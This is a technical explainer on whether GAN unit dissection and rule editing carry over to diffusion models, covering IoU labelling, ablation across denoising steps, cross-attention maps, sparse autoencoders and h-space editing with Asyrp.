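# Extending unit dissection and rule editing from GANs to diffusion models

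## What did unit dissection show in GANs, and how does a diffusion model work differently?

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into a picture. Training on photographs adjusts its millions of numerical weights until the pictures look right. Nobody decides what each weight does, so interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of the network do what. Between 2018 and 2020, a group around David Bau at MIT had unusual success with generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading kind of generator. In a method called unit dissection, the group found channels inside a GAN that corresponded to trees, doors or sofas, turned them off and on, and measured how the objects disappeared and appeared. The group also did rule editing, which changes the weights themselves so that the generator follows a new rule.

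Diffusion models have since displaced GANs in most image generation. They generate an image by running one network many times, removing a little noise each time. How far unit dissection and rule editing apply to diffusion models depends on what dissection measured in a GAN and on what changes when a network runs fifty times per image instead of once.

### Labelling the units of a GAN

Training a GAN involves two networks. The generator makes images from random vectors, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator can make images without the discriminator.

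In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) worked with Progressive GANs, whose makers had trained versions on photographs of churches, kitchens, conference rooms and other scenes from the LSUN collection. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the dimensions in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. A vector of 512 random numbers passes through 15 convolutional layers to produce a 256×256 image. Each layer outputs a stack of grids. The first layers produce 512 grids of 4×4 positions, layer4 produces 512 grids of 8×8, and the grids keep growing until they reach the size of the image. Each grid is one channel of the layer, which the group calls a unit.

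A chosen layer outputs $r = h(z)$ given the random vector $z$, and the remaining layers turn $r$ into the image $x = f(r)$. The remaining layers have no other input, so $r$ must contain everything needed to draw any trees in the image. Bau and his co-authors asked whether a few identifiable units hold the information about trees, separately from the rest.

Their labelling procedure starts from a finished image. They take one unit's grid, enlarge it to the size of the image, and mark every position where the value exceeds a threshold. A separate segmentation network, which assigns pixels to classes such as "tree" or "sofa", marks the pixels of one concept in the same image. The score is the overlap of the two masks divided by the area they cover together, the intersection over union (IoU), computed over many images:

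$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map of unit $u$, $s_c(x)$ is the segmenter's mask for concept $c$, and $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold. The 2018 paper sets the threshold where the unit's mask is most informative about the concept. The unit takes the label of the concept with the highest score. A score above 0.05 counted as a match.

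In a dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units in layer3 matched tables or table parts, and the best-known of them reached an IoU of 0.34. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in layer4 matched sofas. The tables that activated a single unit differed in colour, material and viewpoint, so the unit was not responding to one pixel pattern. The first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onward the units matched edges, materials and colours.

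The low IoU of 0.34 partly reflects how rough the measurement is. An 8×8 grid enlarged 32 times is too coarse to follow the outline of a chair leg, and the segmenter itself averaged an IoU of only 23.4% on objects when tested against human annotation. Bau and colleagues also compared the labels with human judgments, collecting 3,728 short descriptions of what units in layer4 of a living-room generator responded to. Annotators agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units, less than half of the layer. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those 201, and raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate. Many of the misses came from gaps in the segmenter's vocabulary. For example, one unit responded to the white bars of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmenter had no class.

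### Forcing units off and on

A unit can line up with trees without having any part in drawing them. To test for a causal role the group intervened on the layer. Ablation sets a group of units $U$ to zero at chosen positions $P$, and insertion sets them to a high constant $k$, the typical activation where the concept is present. All other values in the layer stay as they were, and the remaining layers then draw the image:

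$$x_a = f(0,\ r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\ r_{\text{rest}})$$

The average causal effect of the units on a concept is the difference in how much of the concept the segmenter finds in the two versions:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\,[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\,[s_c(x_a)]$$

GAN Dissection divides the effect on a concept by how often that concept ordinarily appears, so that rare and common objects can be compared. Single units rarely had much effect, so the paper looks for sets of units. Testing every subset of 512 units is impractical, so it gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1, tunes all the weights together to maximise the effect with a penalty on large weights, and keeps the 20 units with the highest weights.

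In church scenes, ablating tree units removed trees and left the buildings in place. In the 2020 paper, switching off the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, so the generator had evidently computed parts of the building that the trees would have hidden. Nearly half of the tree area survived, so those 20 units were important for trees but were not the only way the generator produced them. Similarly, the kitchen generator sometimes produced large windows when a window unit was inactive.

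Success varied with the object and the scene. In conference rooms, turning off 20 units was enough to erase most people, curtains and windows, but it only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as chairs in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues reasonably guess that a generator can't easily leave out objects that define a scene, because conference rooms without chairs, for example, rarely appear in the training photographs.

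Inserting doors by forcing the same 20 door units to the same values produced doors whose size and style suited the wall around them, but produced no door on a tree or in the sky. The researchers traced the inserted signal and found that it grew through the later layers, up to about layer12, but grew less where the surroundings were trees or sky. So even within one pass, later layers can suppress an intervention made in an earlier one. The researchers left open how this happens.

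In the experiment with the cleanest control, the researchers looked through the images that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units in layer4 that were associated with visible defects, which took about ten minutes. Switching these units off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images depart from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from the particular units chosen.

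On the project page for *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) also describe a painting app based on the method. Each of its buttons, such as "door" or "brick", controls 20 units. Drawing with a button forces its units on under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. The generator then produces the pixels, so a user who tries to draw a door in the sky may not get one.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited a generator's weights instead of its activations. They treated one layer as an associative memory and overwrote a single rule stored in it, so that horses wore hats or treetops grew out of church towers. The change applied to every image the generator made afterwards, with no further intervention.

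### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns from spoiled photographs. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The index $t$ is the noise level. As $t$ rises, the factor $\alpha_t$ falls from close to 1, where the photograph is nearly intact, to close to 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the added noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained such a network with a plain squared error over 1,000 noise levels, using the same weights at every level. On LSUN scenes, which Bau's group had also used, its images were about as good as those of a Progressive GAN.

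Generation runs the process backwards from pure noise. Each application of the network is a denoising step, and "early" steps are the ones at high noise. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the step in a form that much later work on editing relies on, usually under the name DDIM. The network's noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ first yields an estimate of the finished image, the clean prediction, by solving the mixing equation for $x_0$:

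$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The next, slightly less noisy image is then

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 \;+\; \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon \;+\; \sigma_t\,n$$

where $n$ is fresh random noise. The first term is the clean prediction, scaled down. The second points back towards the current noisy image and restores most of the noise. In effect the network guesses the final picture, and the sampler then covers the guess with slightly less noise than before and asks for another. With $\sigma_t = 0$ the random term drops out and the starting noise alone fixes the picture, as the random vector does in a GAN. That is useful for causal work, because two runs from the same noise, one with an intervention and one without, differ only through the intervention. With $\sigma_t > 0$ the experimenter has to reuse the same random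 draws as well, as Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) did in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*.

An intervention on the network can change the predicted clean image a good deal but the next noisy image only a little, because its effects through the two terms partly cancel. Suppose an ablation at one step changes the noise estimate by $\delta$, with $\sigma_t = 0$, $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.6$. The clean prediction then moves by $-\delta$. The next noisy image moves by $-0.77\,\delta$ through the first term and $+0.63\,\delta$ through the second, a total of about $-0.14\,\delta$.

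A diffusion model is slow because it runs its network repeatedly to make each image. Song and colleagues reported in 2020 that generating 50,000 small images took about 20 hours with the original 1,000-step sampler and under a minute with a GAN. Their sampler skips most of the noise levels and cut the time by a factor of 10 to 50, but it still runs the network many times per image.

### The network inside each step

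For several years, diffusion models nearly always used a U-Net, a design that *U-Net* (2015) introduced for biomedical images. One half of the network shrinks the image in stages while adding channels, and the other half enlarges it again. At each stage, skip connections copy feature maps from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The narrow middle is called the bottleneck, and its activations over all denoising steps, known as h-space, became a popular place to make edits. The bottleneck does not fully describe the image, because the output also depends on the maps copied through the skip connections. In a GAN, by contrast, everything after layer4 depends on layer4 alone.

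Nearly all modern large image and video generators work on small compressed arrays, called latents, rather than on pixels, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an autoencoder, with one network (the encoder) that compresses an image into a latent and another (the decoder) that restores it. The diffusion model then works entirely on latents, and the decoder turns the last one into pixels. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, compresses a 256×256 colour image into a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position.

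Rombach's group also gave the U-Net a way to take in text. In cross-attention layers, each image position issues a query $Q$, each word of the prompt supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the position receives a weighted mixture of the values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The weights depend on how well the query matches each key, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. A position where a horse is forming can therefore give most of its weight to the word "horse".

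Text has a stronger hold on the image when the sampler exaggerates it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the condition at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and without one. At each denoising step the sampler runs the network both ways and overshoots:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

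A larger $w$ gives images that fit the condition better and vary less. (Other papers write the scale as $s = 1+w$.) Guidance can also amplify the effect of an ablation. If an ablation shifts both predictions by the same $\delta$, the guided estimate shifts by $\delta$. If the experimenter ablates only the run with the prompt, the guided estimate shifts by $(1+w)\,\delta$, or $7.5\,\delta$ when $s = 7.5$. Two studies could ablate the same unit and report very different effects for this reason alone.

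Transformers have since displaced the U-Net. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) cut the latent into small patches, turned each patch into a vector and passed the sequence through a stack of transformer blocks, the design behind large language models. Their largest diffusion transformer has 28 blocks and vectors of 1,152 numbers. With patches of 2×2, a 32×32 latent becomes 256 vectors, and that count stays the same from the first block to the last, so there is no bottleneck. The timestep and the image's class rescale activations in every block, in the same way for all patches. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds that the design's only notion of space is what it learns from data. A unit can still be defined as one of the 1,152 positions in the vector. Its values across all patches, laid out on the 16×16 grid, form a map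 that can be compared with a segmentation mask. But the grid no longer goes from coarse to fine through the network, as it did in the GANs where Bau's group found objects in the middle layers and textures at the end.

*oboro* (2025) reports that mainstream models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL used U-Nets until about 2023, and that successors such as Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers. Some of these transformers take in text through cross-attention. Others keep separate weights for text and image but process both in one joint attention, as *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) explains. An edit aimed at a U-Net's bottleneck or its separate cross-attention layers has no exact target in these joint-attention models. Many newer generators also train the network to predict the direction from noise to image rather than the noise, but they still build the image over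 a series of steps.

### One unit, many values

For a given random vector, a unit in a GAN has one value per image position, so a unit in layer4 of the church generator has 64 values. A unit in a diffusion model has one value per position at each step. With a grid of the same size and 50 steps, that makes 3,200 values, and guidance doubles the total to 6,400.

Computing IoU for a diffusion model requires choosing which denoising step's activation map to use, a choice that doesn't arise with a GAN. Getting the segmentation mask is also difficult. At an early step, the noisy image contains nothing to segment, and the prediction of the clean image is blurred because squared error favours the average of all the images that could lie under the noise. A researcher can compare an early map with the finished image instead, but the network runs many times between the two.

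Ablation changes more deeply in a diffusion model, because each step's output is the next step's input. The formula $x_a = f(0, r_{\text{rest}})$ keeps every other unit in the layer at its original value, which let Bau's group attribute a missing tree to the units they had switched off. In a diffusion model, the other units keep their values only within the step where the ablation happens. The network then takes the altered output as input, so every later activation in every layer can differ, including the ablated unit's own if the experimenter stops ablating it. The door signal inserted in the GAN had about ten more layers to pass through. A signal inserted at step 10 of 50 passes through the remaining layers in that step and then through the whole network 40 more times. The experimenter must also choose the steps at which the unit is off, and 50 steps allow $2^{50}$ schedules for a single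 unit, each with its own average causal effect.

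## Do the internal features of a diffusion model match labelled objects?

Labelling is the less demanding half of unit dissection because it needs only activation maps and object masks. In a diffusion model, the masks are hard to obtain at the early steps. The first researchers to look for objects in these activations avoided the problem by starting from photographs that people had already labelled.

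### Noised photographs and pixel classifiers

Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, added noise to a real photograph and ran the denoising network, a U-Net, on it once. They enlarged its activations to the size of the photograph, giving each pixel its own list of numbers. A small neural network, the pixel classifier, then learned to predict from that list what the pixel showed, such as "mane" or "saddle". Annotators had labelled the clean photographs by hand. Each diffusion model had learned from one kind of picture, such as horses or faces, without any text.

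To find where labels were easiest to predict, the group trained a separate classifier on each of the 18 blocks in the U-Net's decoder, at a range of noise levels. Each classifier was trained on 20 images and tested on 20 others. The middle blocks gave the best results at every noise level. Classifiers generally did better at low noise, which corresponds to late denoising steps, than at high noise, where the activations were mostly uninformative. Large objects could be identified at higher noise levels than small ones. The deeper blocks, nearer the bottleneck, were better for large objects, and the shallower blocks were better for small ones.

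The final method joins activations from five blocks at three low noise levels (50, 150 and 250 out of 1,000), giving 8,448 numbers per pixel, and combines the votes of ten classifiers. Trained on 20 to 40 labelled photographs, it reached a mean IoU of 65.0% on horses (21 classes), 59.1% on faces (34), 53.7% on cats (15) and 49.4% on bedrooms (28). DatasetGAN, an earlier method built on a GAN's activations, scored 45.4%, 57.0%, 36.5% and 31.3%. Part of that gap came from the training pictures, since DatasetGAN has to learn from images that the GAN made. When Baranchuk's group trained their own classifiers on GAN images, the horse score fell only to 60.0%, but the cat score fell to 41.1%, which removed most of the lead over DatasetGAN on cats.

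*Diffuse2Seg* (2026) also needed few labels. After fine-tuning on 100 labelled images, its segmentation model, which is derived from a diffusion model, reached 93.5% of the recall of a reference model trained on 100,000.

These scores don't show that the network contains a horse unit, because the classifier can find an object in a pattern spread over hundreds of channels, none of which matches the object on its own. The first layer of the smaller classifier alone has 8,448 × 128 weights, about 1.1 million, whereas Bau's group could adjust only the threshold and the choice of concept when they scored a single GAN unit. Suppose one unit responds to manes and grass, and another to grass alone. A classifier could mark the manes exactly by subtracting the second from the first, but the first unit on its own would overlap poorly with manes in any picture with a lot of grass.

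The group also sorted the activations into five clusters without using labels, and the clusters from the middle blocks covered coherent objects and parts. Object identity is therefore a prominent pattern in the activations, which can be found without training a classifier. But the clusters, like the classifiers, use all the channels of a block at once.

A classifier can also pick up information that the network never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) checks for this by ablating, in turn, the features that a classifier relies on, the features to which the model's output is sensitive, and an equal number of random features, then comparing the damage. Baranchuk's group did not need this test because they succeeded in building a good segmenter, which was their goal.

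### Maps from words

Text-to-image models can label image regions more directly, because their cross-attention layers already link image positions to words. In *What the DAAM* (2022), Tang, Liu and colleagues used those links to segment images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0. For each word of the prompt, they enlarged the attention maps from every layer, head and denoising step and summed them into one map. The word's mask consisted of the positions where this map exceeded a set fraction of its maximum.

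Annotators hand-segmented the nouns in 200 generated images to provide a reference. Half the images came from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped at random, which gave combinations probably absent from the model's training data. With the best threshold, mean IoU over all nouns was 60.7% on the ordinary set and 58.3% on the swapped set. Marking the whole image as the object scored about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a segmenter trained on labelled masks, scored about 71%. Leaving out either the early or the late steps lowered the scores.

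The maps also help explain some failures. Asked for "a giraffe and a zebra", the model often drew only one of them. The maps for pairs of related nouns like these overlapped with an IoU of 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for unrelated pairs. Both objects appeared in more than 70% of images when the overlap was low, but in at most 36% when it was high. Adjectives also spread beyond the nouns they described. In a prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" covered far more than the shovel. Changing the word to "wooden" while holding the attention maps fixed made the shed wooden too.

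Each mask corresponds to a word, not to any one component of the network, because it sums attention over every head and layer. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) gets a little closer to individual components by selecting the attention heads that respond most to a concept instead of averaging over all of them.

Many newer diffusion transformers have no separate cross-attention layers to read. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) works with one of these, Flux-Schnell, by adding concept tokens, such as "cat" or "sky", beside the prompt. The tokens pass through the model's existing text weights. They attend to the image patches and to each other, but the patches and the prompt don't attend to them, so the picture stays the same. At each layer the attention operation outputs one vector per patch and one per concept,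 and the dot product of a patch's vector with a concept's vector measures how well the patch fits the concept. Averaging these products over the last ten layers that keep separate text and image weights gives a map for each concept, without any training.

The group tested the method on noised real photographs, with these results in mean IoU (%):

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
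|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux-Schnell | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
| Plain attention maps | Flux-Schnell | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62 | 45.01 | not tested |

The last column is the most informative because its images contain several classes, which a method has to tell apart. ConceptAttention's lead over the other maps is much wider there than on ImageNet-Segmentation, where photographs mostly show one central object and every method that accepts text is given that object's name. DINO, a vision model that takes no text, scored 69.44% on ImageNet-Segmentation, so finding the foreground is enough to do well on it. The two Flux rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same model. They indicate that the attention outputs locate objects better than the attention weights do.

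### Which picture should supply the mask?

Baranchuk's and Helbling's groups took their masks from photographs, and Tang's group took theirs from finished generated images. Masks could also come from segmenting the model's prediction of the clean image at the step in question. This choice doesn't arise with a GAN, because there is only one image to use.

If the mask comes from the final image, the IoU of an early map measures how well the map predicts the object's final position and shape. The mask is sharp and shows what the model generated. But a low score is ambiguous, since the object may have moved or changed shape during the later steps.

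The clean prediction comes from the same denoising step as the map, so a high score would mean that the unit marks what the network represents as a tree at that step, wherever the tree ends up in the final image. However, segmenters trained on sharp photographs can't be expected to work well on the blurred early predictions. None of the studies above used this option.

A photograph with added noise has human labels, and the same mask applies at every noise level. But the model is processing an existing picture rather than generating one, and the photograph's content disappears from the input as the noise rises. Low scores at high noise may therefore reflect this loss and be weak evidence about the unit. Helbling and colleagues found that a middle noise level, 500 out of 1,000, worked best, rather than the cleanest input.

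Here is an invented example. An object covers 100 pixels of the finished image. At an early step a unit is active on 160 pixels, 60 of them on the object. At a late step it is active on 90, with 80 on the object:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{early}} = \frac{60}{160+100-60} = 0.30, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{late}} = \frac{80}{90+100-80} \approx 0.73$$

The unit seems to have become more precise, but it may have been accurate from the start. Suppose the object in the early clean prediction was a smear of 150 pixels, and the unit covered 140 of them. The early IoU against that mask is 140/170, or 0.82. Pooling the pixels of both steps against the final mask gives 140/310, or 0.45, which describes neither step. An IoU for a diffusion model therefore means little unless the researcher states both the step and the source of the mask.

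### A rough layout in the first step

Two studies seem to disagree about the early denoising steps, and their different masks probably explain much of the conflict. Baranchuk's group found the activations mostly uninformative at high noise. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) reported that activations from the very first step already predict roughly where objects will appear. Baranchuk's group used masks of photographs, and heavy noise leaves almost nothing of a photographed horse, so no activation can locate it. Tinaz and colleagues used masks of generated images. With deterministic sampling, the starting noise and the prompt determine where the horse will go, so the first step's activations can carry that information before anything is visible. The models differed too, and the one Tinaz and colleagues studied,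 Stable Diffusion 1.4, was also given a prompt.

They labelled sparse features instead of channels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Here each vector had 1,280 numbers and the dictionary had 5,120 features, of which only 10 or 20 could be active at one position. The group trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps, for three U-Net blocks at or near the bottleneck, and for the runs with and without the prompt. For the runs with the prompt, the SAEs reproduced 37% to 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features miss a good deal of what those blocks compute.

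To label the features, the group generated images from 40,000 prompts and passed each finished image through a chain of vision models. One listed the objects present, a second located them and a third drew their masks. Unlike the segmenter in the GAN work, the first two aren't limited to a fixed list of classes. A feature received an object's name if its activation map overlapped the object's mask with an IoU above 0.5. This is ten times the cut-off that Bau's group used, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the maps, activation thresholds and segmenters differ. A feature could receive several names, and the group summarised its meaning by averaging their word embeddings, which are vectors that place related words close together.

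Some features marked objects or regions, while others were active across the whole picture and seemed to relate to style. A few appeared only in particular corners or along edges, whatever the picture showed, and the group suspects that these are artefacts of SAE training. The labels also became more specific, with the average similarity between different features' meanings falling from 0.433 at the first step to 0.344 at the last. In one late map of a church, the "church" region left out the doors and windows, apparently because more specific features covered them.

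To predict the layout, the group looked up the most active features at each position, combined their word embeddings and compared the result with the embedding of a noun from the prompt. Positions with a close match formed the predicted mask. On 5,000 new prompts, masks predicted from the bottleneck features at the first step had an IoU of about 0.26 against the finished image, and accuracy levelled off by the middle step. The block just after the bottleneck did better, partly because its grid is finer (16×16 positions rather than 8×8).

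For comparison with the score of 0.26, marking the whole picture scored about 0.20 in Tang's test. That test used different images and masks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the early bottleneck signal is weak on average, even if some examples look striking. The interventions are better evidence than these scores.

### Moving objects and changing style

For the interventions, Tinaz and colleagues chose an object and a quadrant of the image, and gathered every bottleneck feature whose labels included the object's name. Inside the quadrant they added those features' directions $f_c$ to the block's output $\Delta$, and outside it they subtracted them:

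$$\tilde\Delta[i,j] = \begin{cases} \Delta[i,j] + \beta \sum_c f_c & \text{inside the quadrant} \\ \Delta[i,j] - \sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

This combines insertion and ablation in a single edit. They applied it throughout the first 40% of the schedule, the next 40% or the last 20%. An edit succeeded if CLIPSeg placed the object's centre of mass in the chosen quadrant, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance.

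To change an image's style, they added one feature, such as one for cartoons or paintings, at every position. They counted an edit as successful if it made the image match the style's labels better according to CLIP, a model that scores how well images and words match. LPIPS, in the last column, measures how different two pictures look.

| Part of the run | Object in chosen quadrant | Style edit succeeded | Mean gain in CLIP similarity | Change to image (LPIPS) |
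|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits moved objects. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, while middle-stage ones changed the style but kept the layout. In one middle-stage example, adding "book" features to the top-left quadrant turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book that filled most of the scene did not move. Final edits altered little beyond texture, yet they had a 78% success rate for style because that measure is lenient and counts any rise in similarity.

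The stages differed in more than timing. The strength $\beta$ of the object edits was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, and the final stage was half as long as the others. Each stage also had its own SAE, so the features differed, and the group paired style features across stages by the similarity of their labels. A middle-stage edit ten times stronger might not have moved the book either, since the weaker ones already distorted the image. Still, the table compares the best-known setup for each stage and doesn't isolate the effect of time.

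Large values of $\beta$ were necessary early on. Tinaz and colleagues suspect this was because information bypassed the edit through the U-Net's skip connections and through the run without the prompt. They expect diffusion transformers not to have the skip-connection problem.

Using a separate SAE dictionary for each step also makes dissection harder, because a feature in one SAE may have no counterpart in the next, while a channel is the same unit at every step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) instead learns one dictionary from whole trajectories, and *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one for all steps and several U-Net blocks.

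### What overlap leaves open

IoU labelling drew criticism well before anyone tried it on diffusion models. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) examines network dissection, the method for image classifiers from which Bau's group developed the GAN version. The method's cut-off for a match was an IoU of just 0.04. Even in the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units met it, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, and the best examples shown reached about 0.30. One concept, "airplane", matched up to 37 units. Overlap also did not establish a unit's function. When researchers removed units from a classifier, accuracy on the affected class fell by around 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case.

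The complaint that IoU scores are low is partly unfair, because the way masks are made limits the scores. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes a procedure in which a unit's mask contains only the top 0.5% of its activations. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a mask entirely inside the concept would score only 0.5/5, or 0.10, while a mask placed at random would score about 0.005. A score of 0.04 would then be about eight times the chance level and 40% of the maximum. But it wouldn't show that the unit represents only that concept. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) gives an example from a scene classifier, in which the concepts with high IoU for one neuron included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", which look little alike.

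The objection about function is more serious. The 2023 critique credits GAN dissection with addressing it, because Bau's group forced units on and off. Tinaz and colleagues partly address it. They use a cut-off of 0.5, which addresses the complaint about low thresholds, and their interventions show that labelled features can affect the picture. But they edited all the features for an object together, so the 80% result applies to the whole set, and any one feature in it might have no effect.

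### The full procedure on a diffusion model

No published study appears to have run the whole GAN procedure, from unit-by-unit IoU to average causal effect, on a diffusion model. The computation required is probably one reason. Testing a layer of 1,152 channels one at a time over 50 denoising steps takes about 110 times as many network runs as testing 512 channels in a GAN, and guidance doubles that number.

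The closest work to channel dissection is *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026), in which Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues studied five recent diffusion transformers, including Flux and Qwen-Image models. In each layer, a few channels have far larger values than the rest. The researchers split image patches into two clusters by their values on the 12 largest channels in FLUX.2-klein at the last denoising step. They used the cluster with the stronger activations as a foreground mask. The mask's mean IoU with a segmentation of the finished image peaked at about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 smallest channels. Random channels fell in between.

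Turri and colleagues also zeroed the largest channels at every layer and step. Image quality collapsed, while zeroing the same number of the smallest channels had little effect. This is a weak control, because zeroing a value that is already near zero changes little. The study does use real channels, an overlap score and an ablation. But it scores channels in sets, separates only foreground from background, and measures the damage to the whole image, so it can't show whether any one channel draws trees.

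Other studies test causal effects without using masks. *Cones* (2023) uses the gradient of a training loss to select "concept neurons", which are individual weights in the attention layers. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) ablates components of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and uses an image classifier to check whether the object is still there, but this doesn't measure how much of the object vanished or from where. In *DifFRACT* (2026), Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov found learned features of FLUX.1-schnell by browsing and by contrasting prompts, then scaled them up and down. Annotators judged the finished images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

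Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, start from the premise that an interpretable feature may be useless for control. They describe each SAE feature of a diffusion transformer by the image patches that activate it most, find the feature closest to a request such as "red dress", and add its direction inside a mask of the dress. The mask comes from the finished image of an unedited run and applies at every step. When they picked the best strength for each case, a single feature achieved up to 86% of the gain from a comparison method that had access to a target image's activations. They used the same image-text model, SigLIP 2, to choose the features and score the results, which may have inflated the scores. Two of the three generators tested make an image in a single denoising step, so there is no choice between an early and a late map.

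## Does a diffusion model have a latent space that can be edited like a GAN's?

People learned to edit GAN images without knowing anything about units. Some directions in a GAN's latent space, the space of its random vectors, have a recognisable meaning. For example, moving the vectors of different faces in the same direction can add a smile to each.

The nearest equivalent to a GAN's latent space in a diffusion model is the starting noise. But the noise has as many dimensions as the image, and pushing it towards a text description tends to distort the image or change the wrong thing. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) instead edited the U-Net's bottleneck, which they named h-space. They also changed the sampler because they concluded that a simpler edit would cancel itself out.

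### Why a shift in the noise seems to cancel

The simplest edit would add a shift $\delta$ to the network's noise estimate at every step. The shift acts through both terms of the DDIM update, the clean prediction and the term that restores noise. Without fresh randomness, the next noisy image moves by

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(-\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\delta$$

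Kwon and colleagues prove that the bracket is close to zero when the noise level barely changes between steps, and conclude that shifting both terms can't change the image. Their fix, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), uses the shifted estimate in the clean-image prediction and the original estimate in the second term. It needs two runs of the network per step instead of one.

Here is what a shift of 1 does to the next image, for a small step and for the larger one in the earlier example:

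| Signal fraction $\alpha$ | Through the clean prediction | Through the second term | Through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | −0.714 | +0.700 | −0.014 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | −0.775 | +0.632 | −0.142 |

Asyrp moves the image about 50 times as far as an ordinary edit would on the small step, but only about 5 times as far on the large step.

But ten steps of 0.01 span the same range as one step of 0.10. If each of the ten receives the same shift, and we ignore how the network reacts to its altered input, the small movements add up to the same −0.142. If the shift continues until the image is clean, the total is −1, which is how far the shift moved the clean prediction. So the cancellation holds within a step, but a shift that keeps the same direction builds up over a whole run.

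The group checked their theorem by adding random noise to both terms, and the finished image looked almost identical to the original. This result is weak evidence about editing, because an edit, unlike random noise, has a consistent direction.

### Learning a shift from words

Asyrp adds a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the U-Net's bottleneck activations, which changes the noise estimate the network outputs. Kwon and colleagues found that a bottleneck shift optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile, whereas a shift applied directly to the noise estimate and optimised for one face distorted other faces.

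Training relies on CLIP, which places images and texts in one vector space. For a smile, the group takes the difference $\Delta T$ between the vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and the difference $\Delta I$ between the vectors for the edited and unedited clean predictions. They then minimise

$$L = \lambda_1\left(1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}\right) + \lambda_2\,\big|\hat{x}_0^{\text{edit}} - \hat{x}_0^{\text{source}}\big|$$

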